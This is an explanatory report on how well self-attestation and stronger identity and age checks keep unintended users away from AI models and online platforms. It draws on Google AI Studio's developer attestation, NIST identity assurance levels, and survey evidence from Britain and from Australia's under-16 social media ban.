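# Can self-attestation gates keep capable AI models away from unintended users?

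## What is an access gate, and whom is it meant to keep out?

An access gate is any check that a person must pass before using a service, an AI model, or a less restricted version of a model. Gates range from ticking a box to meeting an official who compares the person's face with their passport. The simplest kind is self-attestation, in which users state who they are or what they intend to do, and the provider accepts the statement without proof. Gates are meant to keep out unintended users, who are any people the provider's rules exclude, such as children or criminals.

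Some AI developers plan to use access gates to help prevent serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would handle models with dangerous capabilities. It proposes restricting these models to vetted users and uses, alongside monitoring and training the model to refuse harmful requests. How much such a restriction achieves depends on the vetting, which in its weakest form is just asking users whether they qualify.

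### One gate, and what the provider learns from it

Google AI Studio is a website where people try out Google's models and build software with them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March 2026, require users to be 18 or older and in a region where Google offers the service. Users must be developers working for professional or business purposes, not consumer use, and they may not use the service to develop competing models. They accept these conditions before they start.

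Once somebody has accepted, Google knows only that whoever controls the account was willing to accept. The acceptance is no evidence that this person is an adult or has ever written code. For paid use, Google also collects billing history, device identifiers and network addresses, which help it recognise a returning account and guess at a country but don't show that the user is a developer.

The gap became public in autumn 2025. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had answered a question about her with an invented story of misconduct and links to articles that did not exist. On 31 October Google announced that it would withdraw Gemma from AI Studio. Its statement, quoted by VentureBeat, described AI Studio as a tool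 for which "you need to attest you're a developer" and said Google had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there.

People outside the intended group had got in, and Google learned of them from reports. The attestation had given it no way to tell them from other users. Google's account describes no attackers, so this was a mild test of the gate. Google also didn't give the number of non-developers, so the case shows that the gate failed to keep some out, but not how many. Google responded by removing the model, but by 2 April 2026 the larger models of the next generation were available in AI Studio (TNW, 2026), and Google's *Gemma 4* announcement promised "instant access". By then the terms limited access to developers, but Google still relied on users' word that they met this condition.

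### The ladder of checks

Stronger checks exist, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a scale for comparing them in SP 800-63, now in its fourth revision. Its volume on enrolling new users, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), defines identity proofing as establishing, to some degree of assurance, a relationship between someone using an online service and a real-life person. The checker singles out one individual, confirms that the evidence is genuine and the details accurate, and then confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant.

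NIST grades the result as identity assurance level 1, 2 or 3 (IAL1 to IAL3). Self-attestation falls into a lower category, "no identity proofing", in which the provider does not have to link the applicant to any real person. The table shows where the common checks fall on this scale.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves to the user's word | Place on NIST's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Somebody made the statement | Everything in the statement | No identity proofing |
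| Inference from behaviour | The account's activity looks like that of an adult, or of a child | Name, occupation, purpose | No identity proofing |
| Face-based age estimate | The face at the camera looks older than the limit | Name, occupation, purpose | No identity proofing |
| Document with live face picture | A real person of this name and age exists, and the applicant appears to be that person | Occupation, purpose, who else will use the account | IAL1 or IAL2, depending on the evidence |
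| Vetting of an organisation | The organisation exists and does the work it describes | What its staff and customers do with the access | Off the scale, which covers only natural persons |
| Vetting in person | The applicant is the person named, with far less room for forgery | Purpose and future conduct | IAL3 |

Inferring age from behaviour and estimating it from a face are both methods of age assurance, which means finding out how old a user is. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) explain in *Age Assurance Online* why each has a built-in weakness. A provider that infers age from users' activity and the accounts they follow cannot estimate the age of a new user with no history. Face estimation works immediately, but it produces a range of probable ages and cannot reliably distinguish someone just under the limit from someone just over it. The provider therefore has to turn away everyone who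 is not clearly older, including adults who look young. Neither method helps with the other half of Google's condition, that the user be a developer, because both estimate only age.

A checker who asks for documents starts to learn who someone is. Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, an IAL1 check involves collecting one piece of evidence and comparing the person's core details, including a government identifier, with an authoritative or credible source. The checker must also confirm that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for instance by sending a code to a validated address. Comparing faces is optional at this level. IAL2 requires either two pieces of evidence, at least one of them rated "strong", or a single "superior" document, whose data carry the issuer's cryptographic signature. A provider that photographs only a face and one document without such a signature has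 therefore not met the evidence requirement for IAL2.

At IAL3, a trained agent meets the applicant in person, or by video through a kiosk that the checking organisation controls, and the organisation keeps a biometric sample such as a fingerprint or face image. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* matches each level to the attacks it should withstand. IAL1 is meant to limit attacks that scale easily, such as automated sign-ups. IAL2 adds protection against targeted attacks and basic forgery or theft of documents, and IAL3 adds protection against sophisticated attackers and advanced forgery. Organisations are supposed to choose a level based on how much harm would result if an unauthorised user got in.

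The scale has a serious limitation for an AI provider because Temoshok and colleagues leave decisions about a person's suitability for a service out of scope. Identity proofing guards against imposture, so someone who passes IAL3 under their own name and then uses a model to plan a crime has still been proofed successfully by NIST's standard. The core details that NIST recommends checking are name, birth date and address, together with the government identifier it requires. They do not include occupation and could not include intention. Even when a person's identity is certain, their claim to be a security professional may remain unverified.

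### Five kinds of unintended user

Curious children want to see what a product does. They have little money and no adult documents, but parents or older friends may help them, and Rescorla and colleagues note that many age checks fail when an adult cooperates. Minors have less reason to lie about their age if the provider would give them a gentler version of the service than if it would shut them out.

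Users in a blocked country usually want the same things as other customers, and they may well be truthful when they say they are adults and developers. They are excluded because of their location, which web services often infer from a network address, and ordinary privacy software disguises that address.

Competitors are harder to place on the ladder. Google forbids using its services to develop rival models or to extract a model's parameters, but a rival laboratory can truthfully satisfy the other conditions because its staff are adults who write software for a living. Vetting the organisation might expose the rival if it applies under its own name, but checking its engineers' identities would not, because those identities are genuine.

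Criminals mostly want money, and they have tools for defeating identity checks. Temoshok and colleagues list the threats these checks face: automated enrolment with stolen data, forged documents, invented identities, genuine documents used by someone other than their owner, and faked video. NIST designed its levels with such criminals in mind. A criminal may need only one working account and can treat the cost of getting it as a business expense.

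A government that wants a model for espionage can assign staff to spend months getting access. It can also issue passports under false identities. NIST grades identity evidence on the expectation that the issuer confirmed the holder's identity by proper procedures, and that expectation fails when the issuer is a government willing to vouch for a false identity.

A gate can stop a child but not a state because it adds to the time, money or risk of exposure that access involves, and people turn back when these outweigh what the access is worth to them. A request for a document may easily deter a curious child, but it is a trivial obstacle for an intelligence service. Shah and colleagues argue that a developer whose own staff fail to misuse a model cannot conclude that outsiders will fail, since a bad actor may put in far more effort. They propose giving the testers extra advantages to compensate.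 Similarly, a trial in which teenagers fail to get past a check does not show that an intelligence service would fail.

### Three jobs

The most familiar purpose of an access gate is to keep people out, but a gate may also make users traceable and shift legal responsibility onto them. It can serve one of these purposes well and another hardly at all.

A ban holds when the provider can trace accounts to the person behind them. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability as one purpose of identity proofing, with the example of someone changing the release rate of water from a dam. They require an identity service to suspend or close an account when its holder breaks the service's rules. If the service lets one person hold several accounts, it must keep a record linking all those that share a government identifier or the same core details. If a service only asks users to tick a box, someone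 whose account is closed can open another an hour later by ticking the box again.

Protecting users' privacy can make bans harder to enforce. Rescorla and colleagues rate zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that users are old enough without revealing who they are, among the most private age checks. Such a proof may keep a child out, but it gives the provider no name to ban. Even if the provider has seen a document, the ban lasts only as long as the provider keeps information that lets it recognise the person, and NIST requires identity services to delete personal information after an account closes, on a schedule they publish in advance.

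Google makes users responsible for how they, and anyone they share it with, use the content its models generate. Users of its agentic services are "solely responsible" for the actions a model takes on their behalf. A tick-box can assign this responsibility even if it turns nobody away, because it leaves a record that the user agreed. This is probably partly why tick-boxes are popular with providers.

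A contract does not settle who deserves the blame, though. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) reports that the senator said removing Gemma from AI Studio was not enough, and called the affair a failure to oversee a model that more than 200 million people had downloaded. The number of people is doubtful. TNW reported more than 400 million downloads by April 2026, but one person can download a model many times. She was right that the removal was not enough, because it did nothing about copies already on other people's machines.

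The distinction between the jobs matters when a developer cites a gate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Moving responsibility to the user does not by itself make harm less likely.

### Pass rate and completion rate

A good gate has a low pass rate and a high completion rate. The pass rate is the share of unintended users who get through when they try. The completion rate is the share of intended users who finish the check when asked, instead of giving up.

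Suppose ten people try to use a tool meant for developers, and six of them are developers. If the gate is a tick-box and all ten tick it, the completion rate (the share of developers who get in) and the pass rate (the share of outsiders who get in) are both 100%. Now suppose the provider replaces the box with a slow document check. It keeps out three of the four outsiders, so the pass rate falls to 25%. But three of the six developers leave because they cannot find their passports or resent the request, so the completion rate falls to 50%.

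A quicker check that also let in one outsider, but that all six developers finished, would clearly be better than the slow one. The pass rate alone doesn't show this, because it is 25% for both checks, and even a locked door would have a pass rate of zero. Judged by completion rate alone, the quick check is no better than the tick-box, since both are at 100%. Neither rate gives the share of people inside who should not be there, which is four in ten after the tick-box, one in four after the slow check and one in seven after the quick one.

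Under NIST's method for choosing a level, organisations likewise assess first the harm an intruder could do, then the harm the identity system itself could do, for example to privacy or customer experience. They adjust the level accordingly.

The completion rate doesn't show how many intended users finish the check and are wrongly refused. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *AI Studio redirects me to "Available regions for Google AI Studio"*, a self-described adult in the United States who had used AI Studio for months reported landing on a page for people who are too young or in the wrong region. That is one complaint, and nobody can check it, but Rescorla and colleagues cite reported false rejection rates above 10% for age checks that match users against commercial and government records. They also conclude that no technically feasible system could keep out every minor without also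 shutting out many adults.

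## Do tick-boxes and typed birth dates keep anyone out?

A tick-box stops only people who are unwilling to tick it falsely. The evidence on what share of unintended users will lie to get in comes mainly from age limits on e-cigarette sites and social media. Some researchers visited the sites and recorded what a visitor has to do, and others asked children what they had done.

### What a visitor has to do

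*Measuring the Prevalence and Variety of Online Age Gates* (Dhesi and Apthorpe, 2025) examined how e-cigarette sites check visitors' ages. The researchers took the 534 domains with "vape" in the name from a list of the top ten million, used a program to screenshot the first screen of each, and sorted the screenshots by hand. Of the 243 that were real e-cigarette sites, 140 had no age gate on arrival, 100 relied entirely on the visitor's word, and three required an account login. Dhesi and Apthorpe generously counted the logins as verification, since the seller might have collected some proof of age when the customer opened the account.

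Of the 100 self-attestation gates, 81 had a button to confirm that the visitor was over a stated age. Ten had fields for a date of birth. Seven had a button to confirm that the visitor was of "legal age", without specifying that age. The last two displayed an age limit and treated anyone who kept browsing as old enough.

Dhesi and Apthorpe call this "little more than security theater", and they conclude that sellers put up the gates to satisfy the law rather than to keep minors out. The screenshots support the first judgement, but they can't show the sellers' motives. The study also covers only the front page, and a shop could still ask for proof at checkout or on delivery. However, Dhesi and Apthorpe cite Bertrand and colleagues, who found that about three-quarters of 64 online vape shops in Washington DC let customers reach the checkout page without verifying that they were over 21.

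A social media company has a better opportunity to check a user's age, because its users open an account and keep returning to it. For *The Digital Loophole*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues tested sign-up on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube from a desktop computer in Dublin between 4 and 8 November 2024. Three researchers entered the birth date of a 12-year-old, one year below the usual minimum, and then that of a 13-year-old. They did this twice on each platform.

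None of the six companies required an identity document. Five let a visitor who had given too young an age try again with an older one, but X did not. Facebook sometimes asked for a selfie and disabled an account when the researchers supplied an AI-generated face, but it approved other accounts without asking for a picture. The paper is inconsistent about disposable e-mail addresses, which the abstract lists among the weaknesses even though the table of results shows all six platforms blocking them.

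Eltaher and colleagues also graded the platforms on a five-level scale from the IEEE, an engineering standards body. All six fell on the lowest level, "asserted", where the provider assumes that the stated age is true. Under the standard, this level is suitable for services that pose little or no risk to minors, such as a newsletter for children. The researchers placed the betting company Paddy Power, the online bank Revolut and Airbnb on the highest level. Companies can evidently check documents at sign-up when the law or their revenue gives them a reason to.

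In a similar test that autumn, BBC reporters opened accounts on several major platforms by giving an adult's age, and nobody asked them for proof, according to BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'*.

Tests like these show that a false statement is enough to open an account. They don't measure how many children make one, because every tester was an adult who had decided in advance to lie. They also end too early to show whether the companies would have caught the false accounts later. Several platforms look for underage users after sign-up by studying what they post or following up reports from other users. Eltaher and colleagues contacted nobody from their accounts and deleted the accounts after the tests, so the companies had almost no activity to examine.

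The sign-up results are two years old, and British law has changed since then. Some services still ask users to declare their age, though, and then estimate it from their activity, according to *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of Ofcom's July 2026 findings.

### What children admit to

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, set out to estimate how many children have false ages on their profiles. It used the "user age", the age implied by the profile's birth date. A false user age rises every year along with the real one. In Ofcom's example, an 8-year-old boy signs up as a 13-year-old. When he turns 13, his profile gives his age as 18, and the platform may show him adult content.

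Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) reports that 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had a user age of at least 18. The figure comes from a July 2022 pilot survey of 1,039 users of six platforms. Some of the children who named YouTube may have meant YouTube Kids, which allows younger users, and Ofcom warns that this affected the averages.

Ofcom then revised the questionnaire and repeated the survey about every six months. Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* puts the share with an adult profile at 22% in August 2024, after 22% in the summer of 2023 and 21% in early 2024, with no significant change between these waves. Ofcom says the pilot is not comparable with the later waves, so the drop from 32% to 22% is not evidence that fewer children had adult profiles. The pilot's estimate may have been too high because, unlike the later surveys,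 it did not allow for children who had changed the birth date on their profile since opening it.

The results of the fourth wave, which Ofcom published in April 2025, were similar to the earlier ones. Fieldwork ran from 20 January to 3 February 2025, and the final sample was 1,793 children, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*. In its *Notification of proposed changes to the children's online user ages research*, Ofcom then proposed surveying once a year instead of twice because of "minimal changes in trends" from one half-year to the next.

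Ofcom cancelled a fifth wave that was due in early 2026. In its notice, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, Ofcom said that the changing online landscape and the arrival of its own child-protection codes meant that estimating user ages by this method was "no longer feasible". It didn't explain further, but the method suggests a reason. For most children, Ofcom took the age they gave when they opened the profile and added the years since. That calculation stops working once companies begin checking ages and correcting them. Unfortunately, the series ends just before the law it might have helped to evaluate took full effect.

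Ofcom describes the 22% as a minimum. Some children will not admit in a survey that they use a platform under age, and YouGov, which ran the later waves, recruited the children through their parents. In August 2024, a fifth of the sample also did not know what age they had given at sign-up. For them, Ofcom estimated their age at sign-up by subtracting the years since they created the profile from their real age. If the result was under 13, it assumed they had claimed to be 13. Where a child had several profiles with different ages, Ofcom used the oldest.

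Even if Ofcom's 22% adult figure were perfectly accurate, it would not be a pass rate. It leaves out children who lied successfully but have not yet "turned 18" online, such as a girl of 12 who signed up last week as a 13-year-old. The series also covers only children who have a profile, so it excludes any child who entered a true birth date, was refused and gave up. The survey can therefore show that many children got in, but it cannot count those the gate kept out.

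In a newer survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, 32% of the children said they had got past an age restriction in the previous two months. Internet Matters, a British organisation concerned with children's safety online, published the results in May 2026 in *The Online Safety Act*. The fieldwork took place between 15 September and 1 October 2025, about two months after the main child-protection duties of Britain's Online Safety Act came into force.

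The 32% figure covers every method children used to get past age checks, so it is not the share who defeated modern ones. Of all the children, 13% said they had entered a false birth date, 9% had used somebody else's login and 8% somebody else's device. Smaller shares had used a virtual private network, which can conceal a user's location (7%), another person's identity document (6%) or a random photograph in place of their own face (3%). These figures add up to well over 32% because some children used more than one method. At most about two-fifths of the children who got past the checks had entered a false birth date. The rest, at least 19% of all the children, used only other methods.

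*Response to Internet Matters report*, by the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues that a false birth date shows the absence of age assurance, not its failure, because a date field checks nothing. It describes borrowed logins and devices as collusion, comparable to an adult buying age-restricted goods for a child. AVPA has an obvious interest in keeping typed birth dates out of its members' record, and many regulators and researchers do class self-declaration as a form of age assurance, though the weakest. But AVPA is right to ask that false dates be treated as evidence about self-attestation, separately from evidence about document checks, such as borrowed passports.

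Among children asked to verify their age, the share who faced a check that Ofcom regards as highly effective rose from 25% to 43% between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). In January, more than half still faced a weaker one. Internet Matters did its fieldwork near the start of this period and deliberately included weak methods, such as typed birth dates, in its questions about age checks.

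The 13% is a share of all children in the survey, including those who never came across a date field or didn't want to get past one, so like Ofcom's 22%, it isn't a pass rate. It also covers only two months. A child who typed a false date three years ago and has used the account ever since would count in Ofcom's series but not in the 13%. This probably explains much of the gap between the two figures, and they don't contradict each other.

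Children may have been even more reluctant to admit getting round age checks in this survey than in Ofcom's, because parents answered the first set of questions before handing the survey to the child and may well have stayed in the room. But many parents would not have been shocked, since 26% said they had allowed their child to get round an age check, including 17% who had actively helped. In Ofcom's 2022 pilot, up to two-thirds of the 8- to 12-year-olds with profiles had help from a parent or guardian in setting one up. A false statement on a child's account therefore often reflects an adult's decision that the rule should not apply.

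### The case for asking anyway

Providers might still have good reasons to ask for self-attestation. Asking may turn away people who would rather leave than lie. It also informs users of the rules and gives the provider grounds for closing an account if the user's answer turns out to be false. The process is easy for everyone involved, and in one experiment 99% of adults shown a tick-box ticked it.

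The effect on honest users is the most important of these for access, but none of the studies above measures it. The surveys count the people who got in, without comparing them with visitors to a site that has no gate. An experiment could make that comparison by randomly assigning visitors to two versions of the same site, one with a statement to confirm and one without, and counting how many underage visitors carried on in each. The experimenters would need to know the visitors' real ages from another source.

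The Internet Matters survey offers some indirect evidence. About a third (34%) of children who met an age check chose not to complete it. Some said it was too much effort. Others said the request had made them realise that the content was meant for older people, so they stopped trying. Tick-boxes are supposed to turn away this second group, but the survey does not report how large it is or how many of its members had met a tick-box. Among children who encountered age checks, 37% reported facial age recognition and 22% a government document. A child who gives up when asked for a passport might still click a button. A child who gives up on one check may also get in some other way later.

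Asking for a birth date probably does keep some people out. Platforms refuse users who enter an age below the minimum, and at least a few children must enter their true age and stop there. How many do so probably depends on what the platform offers. Few 12-year-olds will let a date field keep them off an app that all their friends use. BBC News spoke to a group of teenagers at a school in Glasgow who all used adult ages on their social media accounts. This was only one group, but they plainly did not think the lie was serious.

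Asking users to attest that they are developers has a further weakness because "developer" is a vague term. Children know how old they are, but it is debatable whether someone who occasionally pastes a script into a website counts as a developer, and such a person can tick the box without feeling dishonest. Some of the people who asked Gemma factual questions in Google AI Studio may have been in that position. A gate with a vague condition would let some unintended users through even if everyone answered honestly.

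A tick-box can give good notice of the rules if it states them. The seven e-cigarette sites that asked visitors to confirm they were of "legal age" did not say what that age was. However, a provider that states the limit also shows underage visitors which answer will work. A blank date field reveals less but gives no notice of the rule. A provider would therefore design the gate differently depending on whether it wanted to inform honest users or catch careless liars.

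The third benefit, grounds for a ban, depends on somebody discovering the lie. Eltaher and colleagues describe how X, Facebook, TikTok and Instagram investigate reports that a user is too young and remove the account if they cannot confirm that its holder is over 13. TikTok told BBC News that it removes thousands of suspected underage accounts every day. The user's earlier statement makes these removals easier to justify but doesn't make them last. One 12-year-old in an Internet Matters focus group said that whenever TikTok detected that she was too young to broadcast live, it banned her for only ten minutes.

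Despite these benefits, a company that admits children only if they claim to be older collects false information about the users it most needs to know about. In the Dublin test, TikTok was the only one of the six platforms that applied default privacy settings and a screen-time limit to users who declared themselves under 18, and YouTube was the only one that notified parents. A child who has claimed to be an adult gets none of these protections. The lie can also cause harm years later, as with the boy Ofcom describes, who reaches 13 with an 18-year-old's profile. For children who lie, a typed birth date may be worse than no question at all, since the company then treats the false answer as a fact.

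### What British regulators now accept

On 12 March 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that it had written to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to ask them to enforce their minimum ages with highly effective checks. It conceded that the Online Safety Act does not explicitly require this. Its evidence was that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 use sites and apps with a minimum age of 13. Some of these children may not have got past an age gate themselves, because YouTube permits younger children to use supervised accounts and some children use a parent's profile. The other 28% include children who never tried to get in. Still, minimum ages have clearly not kept most younger children away from these services.

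The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, published its own appeal on the same day. In its *Open letter to social media and video sharing platforms*, the ICO calls self-declaration "easily circumvented" and tells companies to stop relying on it to keep out children under 13. Its argument is partly that a company that sets a minimum age generally has no lawful basis for handling the personal data of children below it, so each child who lies successfully about their age can leave the company holding data it should not have.

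In *Age Assurance* (25 March 2026), Ofcom and the ICO agree that self-declaration alone is not an effective way to determine users' ages or prevent underage access. Ofcom adds that contract terms restricting users' age, and general disclaimers that everybody should be 18 or over, cannot count as highly effective. Companies may still set a minimum age without enforcing it by a highly effective check, but Ofcom then expects them to assume that underage children are present, include those children in their risk assessment, and make the service suitable for them.

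## How much more do face, document and behaviour checks stop?

British regulators no longer accept a typed birth date as evidence of age, so a service that must keep children out needs a stronger check. Services usually estimate age from a face, read it from a document or infer it from account activity. Each method catches some children who would have entered a false birth date. The best evidence on how many comes from Australia, which banned social media accounts for under-16s in December 2025. Account ownership among 10- to 15-year-olds fell by about a fifth in three months. Of the children who still had accounts, half said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

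### How the checks work, and where they go wrong

Developers train programs to estimate age from a face using photographs of people of known age. The provider then compares the program's estimate with a cut-off. When NIST tested six such programs in 2024, the lowest average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in its 2014 test. Newer programs may well do better, and the error varies with picture quality and the person's age.

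Even an average error of two years matters a great deal near the age limit. The table gives the share of people who would pass on the day they reach each age, assuming that a program's errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age and have an average size of two years. These are illustrative calculations, not test results.

| True age | Pass if the cut-off is 16 | Pass if the cut-off is 18 |
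|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 1% |
| 15 | 34% | 12% |
| 16 | 50% | 21% |
| 17 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 94% | 79% |

With the cut-off at the legal limit of 16, the program would stop nearly all 12-year-olds but let in a third of those who have just turned 15. Setting the cut-off two years higher, known as a challenge age, would keep out most of the 15-year-olds. It would also turn away about two-thirds of 17-year-olds, who are entitled to enter and would then have to prove their age another way. Better software would improve every row of the table, but raising the cut-off to stop more under-16s would still turn away more people who are entitled to enter.

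The provider must also use liveness detection to check that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a picture. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that some British services had left out liveness detection or a challenge age, although Ofcom's guidance lists both as important steps. A good laboratory score is weak evidence of how well the program works on a service that leaves out either step.

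In a document check, the user photographs a passport or similar document. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the birth date, and a second program compares the document's photograph with a live picture of the user's face. A birth date is exact, so someone who is 15 years and 11 months old fails as surely as a 10-year-old. Errors come instead from forged or borrowed documents and from adults who help. Many people around 16 also have few documents to show. Credit card checks, which can confirm that somebody is an adult, will not work for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026).

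Inference from behaviour requires no action from the user. When a model flags an account as a child's, the provider can restrict it or require a stronger check. Ofcom says the method cannot be appropriate for enforcing a minimum age because it cannot assess a new user. Ofcom also found that some of these systems may have failed to identify large numbers of children, and DIGIT, reporting on the findings, added that TikTok was under investigation. Ofcom still lets companies use inference for their child-protection duties if they can show with reliable evidence that it is highly effective.

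### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, and it penalises companies but not children or parents. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers it to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law doesn't prescribe a method. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, explains that platforms cannot rely only on the age a user declares at sign-up and should apply several checks in succession, moving to a stronger one when they have reason to doubt the first result.

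By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by the start of March they had blocked more than 300,000 others. These figures don't measure how many children lost access, because one child may have several accounts, some accounts had been unused, and some platforms counted restrictions on people who had never tried to use the restricted service. eSafety warns against judging compliance by these figures.

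To find out what had happened to the children, eSafety began a study that will follow the same families for more than two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) describes the design and first results. In late 2025, before the law took effect, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, chosen to represent the country, and a parent of each. It surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again in March and April 2026. The published comparison uses the 803 children who were still under 16 and had answered both times.

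Before the law, 52.4% of them had their own account on at least one restricted platform and had used that platform in the past four weeks. Three months after it took effect, 42.1% did, a fall of 10.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The share fell most on YouTube, from 33.2% to 23.3%. It fell from 28.2% to 21.7% on TikTok and from 28.6% to 23.3% on Snapchat. The declines on Instagram and Facebook were too small to rule out chance.

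The totals combine gains and losses. About 37% of all the children had an account at both times, which is roughly seven in ten of those who started with one. Another 5% had gained an account since the law began. About 13% had lost theirs, but most of these children still used a restricted platform, either logged out or through somebody else's account. Only 3% of the sample had lost their accounts and stayed off the restricted platforms for the previous four weeks. Overall use therefore fell much less than ownership, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The law covers only accounts, so a platform could comply fully and still have many young viewers.

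### How much of the fall was due to the law?

eSafety surveyed children before and after the law took effect but had no comparison group of similar children in a country without a ban, so it can't tell how much account ownership would have changed anyway. Some biases probably make the law look less effective than it was. The children were a few months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so ownership would probably have risen without the law. The first survey also began after the government had launched a national publicity campaign, so some families may already have acted. Other biases could make the law look more effective than it was. A child who has heard for months that accounts are forbidden may be less willing to admit to having one, and a child who had an account but hadn't opened it for four weeks counted as having none.

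The survey also cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the publicity. In January and February 2026, eSafety asked 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 about accounts before and after the law. Among parents whose child no longer had an account, 43.6% said the platform had deactivated it, 36.3% said the child had closed an account, and 26.6% said a parent had done so (they could give more than one answer). Some of the decline therefore came from families who complied voluntarily. Tick-boxes are supposed to have the same effect on honest users, but the effect of a national law with a publicity campaign is presumably much larger.

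Those parents reported a steeper fall than the children did, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The two surveys differ in several ways, including the children's ages, and the parents' earlier figure relied on memory. eSafety's later survey suggests another reason to prefer the children's answers. Among parents whose child had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the law to 33.3% after it. Some parents may have believed the ban had worked because their children had stopped telling them about using social media.

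The parents' survey also found that, among underage children who had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban, seven in ten still had one on the same platform. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) incorrectly reported this as seven in ten of all underage children. Most children in the survey had never had an account on any of the ten platforms.

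In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues tried to make up for the missing comparison group by using the age limit itself. They recruited 436 adolescents before the law took effect, followed up 408 of them about three months later, and compared those just under 16 with those just over it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Teenagers a few weeks apart in age should be alike in almost everything except whether the law applies to them, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would probably be due to the law. The researchers found no clear jump in either daily use or time spent.

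That result is weaker than the headlines suggested. Barnes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed an effect of ten or even twenty points. The raw figures moved in the direction the government wanted. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, although with groups this small the difference may be chance. The method also concentrates on children close to their sixteenth birthday, where face estimation makes most of its mistakes, so it provides the least evidence about younger children, whom the checks should stop most easily. But daily use was also stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, so there is little sign of a large effect among them.

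More than 85% of the under-16s in this study were still using restricted platforms. *Why Bans Fail*, a working paper based on a survey of 746 Australian teenagers four months after the law began, similarly found that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. The paper attributes this to the platforms being social. A teenager gains little by leaving while friends stay, so an easily evaded ban may work only once enough of them have left. Most of the banned teenagers believed their peers were still using the platforms.

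If that explanation is right, a check that stops a fifth of children may have little lasting effect, while one that stops most of them could lead the rest to give up social media too. In the eSafety survey, the share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. This is a small sign of change, but a large majority still think so.

### Checks passed and checks never made

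A child can keep an account because a check gave the wrong result or because nobody ran one. Better technology helps only with wrong results. eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and let them give more than one reason.

| Reason the child gave | Share of children who still had an account | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for confirmation of age | 50.2% | No visible check |
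| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | The platform relied on a stated age |
| The platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% | A check was made and passed |
| The child got round the restriction by some other method | 12.0% | A check was made and defeated |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | Unclear |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | Removal worked, but sign-up did not stop the child |
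| The child used a virtual private network | 7.4% | The child avoided the check |
| A parent reported the account but the platform kept it | 4.1% | No action after a warning |
| The child appealed and won | 2.5% | The platform reversed a correct decision |

The two most common answers both describe a platform that did not test what it had been told. The parents' survey supports this, since 66.8% of parents whose child had kept an account said the platform had not yet asked for verification. However, the answers don't cleanly separate missing checks from failed ones. The table combines several platforms, so one child may have passed a face scan on TikTok and never met a check on YouTube. Children also cannot see when a platform infers their age from behaviour. If a model wrongly concluded that an account holder was an adult, the child would truthfully say that nobody had asked. Some of the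 50.2% may therefore reflect failed checks rather than missing ones.

The eSafety compliance update suggests that many checks were missing. Most platforms made no independent check at or near sign-up. Some chose not to estimate age from behaviour, even where they already had a model for it, and other platforms' models seemed to take months to flag a child with confidence. When a user entered too young an age, some platforms blocked them for only a few hours. Parents who reported an underage account sometimes had to prove they were the parent with a lawyer's letter, but the same platforms did not ask for such proof from someone vouching that a child was old enough.

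Platforms that did check ages often did it badly. At least one wrote to children who had already given an age under 16 and offered them a check that could raise it. The company told eSafety that it wanted to help people who had entered their age wrongly. But a child who gives their age as 14 has little reason to lie, and the platform was inviting that child to replace a credible answer with an estimate from a method known to err most near the age limit. Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, against a recommended maximum of five, and each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong result.

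The closest thing to a pass rate for children who took an age check comes from a survey by the market research company Pureprofile. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 31% of the children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and that close to half of these said they had passed as older than 16. The survey relied on children's own accounts, not a controlled test, and didn't measure how many attempts they needed. If the figures are roughly right, about 15% of all the children surveyed had passed a scan they should have failed, and 69% had never faced one.

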